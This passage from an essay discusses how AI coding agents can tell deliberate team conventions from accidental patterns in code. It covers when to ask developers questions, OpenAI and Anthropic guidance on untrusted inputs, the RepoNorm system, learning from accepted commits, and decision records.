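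Records of decisions are often missing too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone chose the format deliberately, and 20% of such choices leave a record an agent could find. If the agent searches and finds nothing, the chance of a deliberate choice falls only to 44%. An agent that took the lack of a record to mean nobody had chosen the format would therefore often be wrong, which is another reason not to change working code just because nobody has explained it.

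Another objection is that agents that distrust existing code will make inconsistent changes, which reviewers dislike. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Commit* that maintainers routinely reject working AI-written code because it ignores the project's conventions and reimplements functions the project already has. They don't report how many such rejections occur, but the complaint is plausible.

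An agent can give a pattern little weight as evidence of what people want and still follow it. If it has to depart from the pattern, as with the payment function, it can explain why in the pull request. If the team decides to replace a format, the agent can propose converting all the lists together or leave them for later clean-up work like OpenAI's. Wrapping one list out of ten without telling anyone would be the worst option, since the next agent would probably ignore the change.

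### When a question is worth the interruption

A developer who had to approve every function name would soon stop using the agent. A rough calculation can show which questions are worth asking:

expected cost of not asking = chance that the agent's choice is wrong × cost of changing it later

Suppose a question takes five minutes of a developer's time, and there is a 59% chance that the team wants bare lists. An agent that returns a bare list without asking has a 41% chance of being wrong. If changing the format later takes two minutes, the expected rework is less than a minute, so the agent should carry on without asking. If a partner's program will read the list and changing it later would take two working days, the expected rework is about six and a half hours, so the agent should ask.

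Many teams won't care about the format. If only one team in ten has a preference, the second figure falls to about 39 minutes, which is still well above five. The two-minute figure also holds only if somebody notices the format before other programs depend on it, and at the invented company nobody did. The best time to ask is therefore just before a choice becomes hard to reverse.

OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2 follows similar reasoning. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to check before doing anything destructive or irreversible, and otherwise to stop and ask only if the scope changes substantially, it can't continue, or the user has to make a decision. The guide also mentions a tool, which developers have to define in their own apps, that lets the model ask a question and keep working on whatever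 doesn't depend on the answer. An agent at the invented company could write the database query for the projects list while it waited to hear about the format.

This makes it easier to ask a question but doesn't help an agent notice that it should ask one. The second agent thought it had found the service's pattern for lists. Telling it to ask when the user must decide would help only if it recognised that nobody had decided yet.

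People may also make up a preference because someone asked for one. A good question would make it easy to say they don't have one, such as "The other lists are bare, so I've kept this one bare. Do you want that for new lists, or doesn't it matter?" If the developer says it doesn't matter, that answer is worth recording too, so that later agents don't treat ten bare lists as a sign of what the team likes.

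### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about files and other agents

Both companies publish documents about how their models should behave, and both distinguish the people a model works for from the material it reads.

OpenAI's Model Spec is built around a chain of command, which ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this framework also covers vague requests, where an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects. The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, classed file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and the model had to treat any instructions in them as information. In a later version, according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, an explicit instruction took priority over an implicit one from the same level.

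On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part, "consider context carefully", as guidance on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), this part also applies to context from tools. Coding agents receive source files through tools.

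Two points in the new version bear directly on the bare list:

- Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model must not confuse its prediction of what a user wants with a decision the user has made.
- Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model compares job offers. It may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

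By the same reasoning, a coding agent could return a bare list because it expects the team to want one, but it should say that this is an assumption. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An undecided format is a difficult case because the evidence is weak and either choice would work.

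Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the companies that build products on its models, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in them as information and judge how reliable they are. For instance, it can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website.

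Anthropic wants Claude to respect standards that people wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they already use. But Claude shouldn't make too many assumptions about what someone "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The constitution also covers work that one agent hands to another. When Claude directs subagents (further agents that each do part of a task), their results come back to it as conversational inputs. The directing agent acts as the subagents' operator or user, so its instructions to them do carry authority. If it finds two bare lists in earlier code and tells ten subagents to return bare lists, each subagent receives that order from a principal, even though no person gave it.

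Instruction files can cause a similar problem. Codex loads AGENTS.md in messages with the same role as the user's, so if one agent writes a rule there that it guessed from the code, a later agent can mistake it for part of the user's request.

These documents mostly specify what a model has to obey. An agent that treats a comment such as "always return lists bare" as information doesn't have to follow it, but this doesn't establish how reliable the information is.

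### Checking a pattern before recording it as a norm

RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, collects a project's norms before an agent starts a task. For each norm, it records the rule, the files it covers, when it applies and any exceptions. It takes some norms from documentation and settings and infers others from the code.

The paper's main example is Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Jinja has functions called filters that transform a value, and some of them return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list.

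1. RepoNorm notices this behaviour in two filters, `first` and `random`, and proposes that every filter that turns a list into a single value should do the same.
2. It looks through the other filters for counterexamples. On an empty list, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty piece of text, so the proposed rule is too broad.
3. It narrows the rule to filters that pick one item from a list, then checks the code again.
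4. It accepts the narrower rule, with links to the supporting code.

The search for counterexamples might have helped with the payment function, because it forces the system to work out which calls the retries are for. RepoNorm also avoids some double counting. It doesn't count agreement between the filters `min` and `max` as two independent pieces of evidence, because they share a helper function, and it doesn't count moved code again in its new place.

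Finally, RepoNorm labels each norm as required, recommended or observed. "Observed" means the code follows a pattern that no document requires or recommends. The bare lists would presumably get this label, and a later agent would learn much more from it than from an unexplained order to return lists bare.

He and colleagues tested the system on 121 tasks from six Python projects. Contribution norms are requirements such as adding tests, updating documentation and following the project's style.

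| Model | All norms followed, without and with RepoNorm | Contribution norms followed, without and with | Tasks that passed every test and norm check, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6%, 72.6% | 33.8%, 49.2% | 4, 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9%, 68.7% | 32.2%, 43.4% | 3, 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6%, 63.4% | 25.3%, 33.3% | 1, 2 |

The gains in the first two columns are statistically reliable, but the small numbers in the last column aren't. Agents miss many requirements that people have written down. Without RepoNorm, for example, one agent's change to Jinja passed 171 checks but lacked the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. Agents used about a third more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) with RepoNorm, but preparing the norms took only about nine minutes per version of a project.

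RepoNorm also misses many norms. In its default form, it fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms that the researchers identified for these tasks. When another model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, RepoNorm covered 84, but the share of sampled entries that were completely correct fell from 86% to 75%.

An entry is "correct" here if it matches the evidence in the repository. The system doesn't weigh that evidence by who wrote it, so it could correctly record an agent's default as a norm that no maintainer ever wanted. This is why the label "observed" is useful, provided later agents don't read it as "required".

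### Learning from changes that people accepted

Li and colleagues' agent learns from a project's history. It attempts each old task without seeing how people solved it, then compares its attempt with the change that experts accepted and updates a set of notes about how the project works. It uses these notes on new tasks.

An agent could separate human choices from defaults well by writing its own version of a change and comparing it with the accepted one. If both use a bare list, the agent learns nothing from the comparison. If the accepted change uses a wrapped list instead, the agent records that the project does something the agent wouldn't have done by itself. These differences are the parts of the code most likely to come from a person's decision.

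But this depends on who made the accepted changes. In the study, domain experts had reviewed and approved every commit. In an ordinary repository, an accepted change may be another model's unexamined work, and the agent would then record that model's defaults as the project's preferences. Li and colleagues warn that agents that learn without expert supervision tend to accumulate self-reinforcing errors.

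The evidence so far is thin. The researchers tested four ways of building the notes on one internal project, with 24 old changes to learn from and 7 new tasks. With the method that produced the largest gain, the files the agent changed overlapped with the experts' by 80% on average, up from 61% without notes. Its changes were 69% longer than the experts', down from 159% without notes.

The notes didn't clearly help with style. In the set-up with separate results for style, AI judges preferred the code written with notes in 27% of comparisons and the code written without them in 38%. Small conventions, such as how a list is formatted, may therefore need an explicit rule.

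### Records that keep the reason and its author

Teams can save later agents much of this detective work by keeping decision records, which are short files that each explain one choice. The invented company's record might look like this:

```
Decision: wrap new lists in "data"; keep tasks and projects bare
Reason: new lists need page links, but the old app can't read a wrapper
Decided by: Priya, in issue 212
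Written by: coding agent
Review when: the old app is gone
```

The record has separate lines for who made the decision and who wrote it down because an agent will often do the writing. The link to the issue lets a later agent check that Priya made this decision. The stated reason helps with cases the record doesn't mention. If someone asks for a list that only the old app will use, an agent can see that the list should probably be bare.

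Most choices don't deserve a record this long. For the rest, agents can keep observed patterns apart from decided rules in the project's notes:

```
Observed: ten lists are bare, nine of them copied from tasks. No decision found.
Decided: show the newest items first (Priya, issue 198).
```

The label should be on every line, since an agent may read one line without its heading. An agent that finds an eleventh bare list can update the count, but it shouldn't change "observed" to "decided" unless a person has decided. Otherwise, repetition would become a rule in the notes, as it can in a generated instruction file.

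A team can also mark a file as the example for new code to follow. This suits agents because they already tend to copy the closest similar file. But an example alone wasn't always enough in Zhu and colleagues' trials, so the team should also write that the marked file takes priority over other code.

The mark should also identify which parts to copy. Otherwise, an agent that needs only the response format may copy the eight lines that sort and filter tasks too. Because agents may later edit the marked file, the mark should identify the version that a person read.
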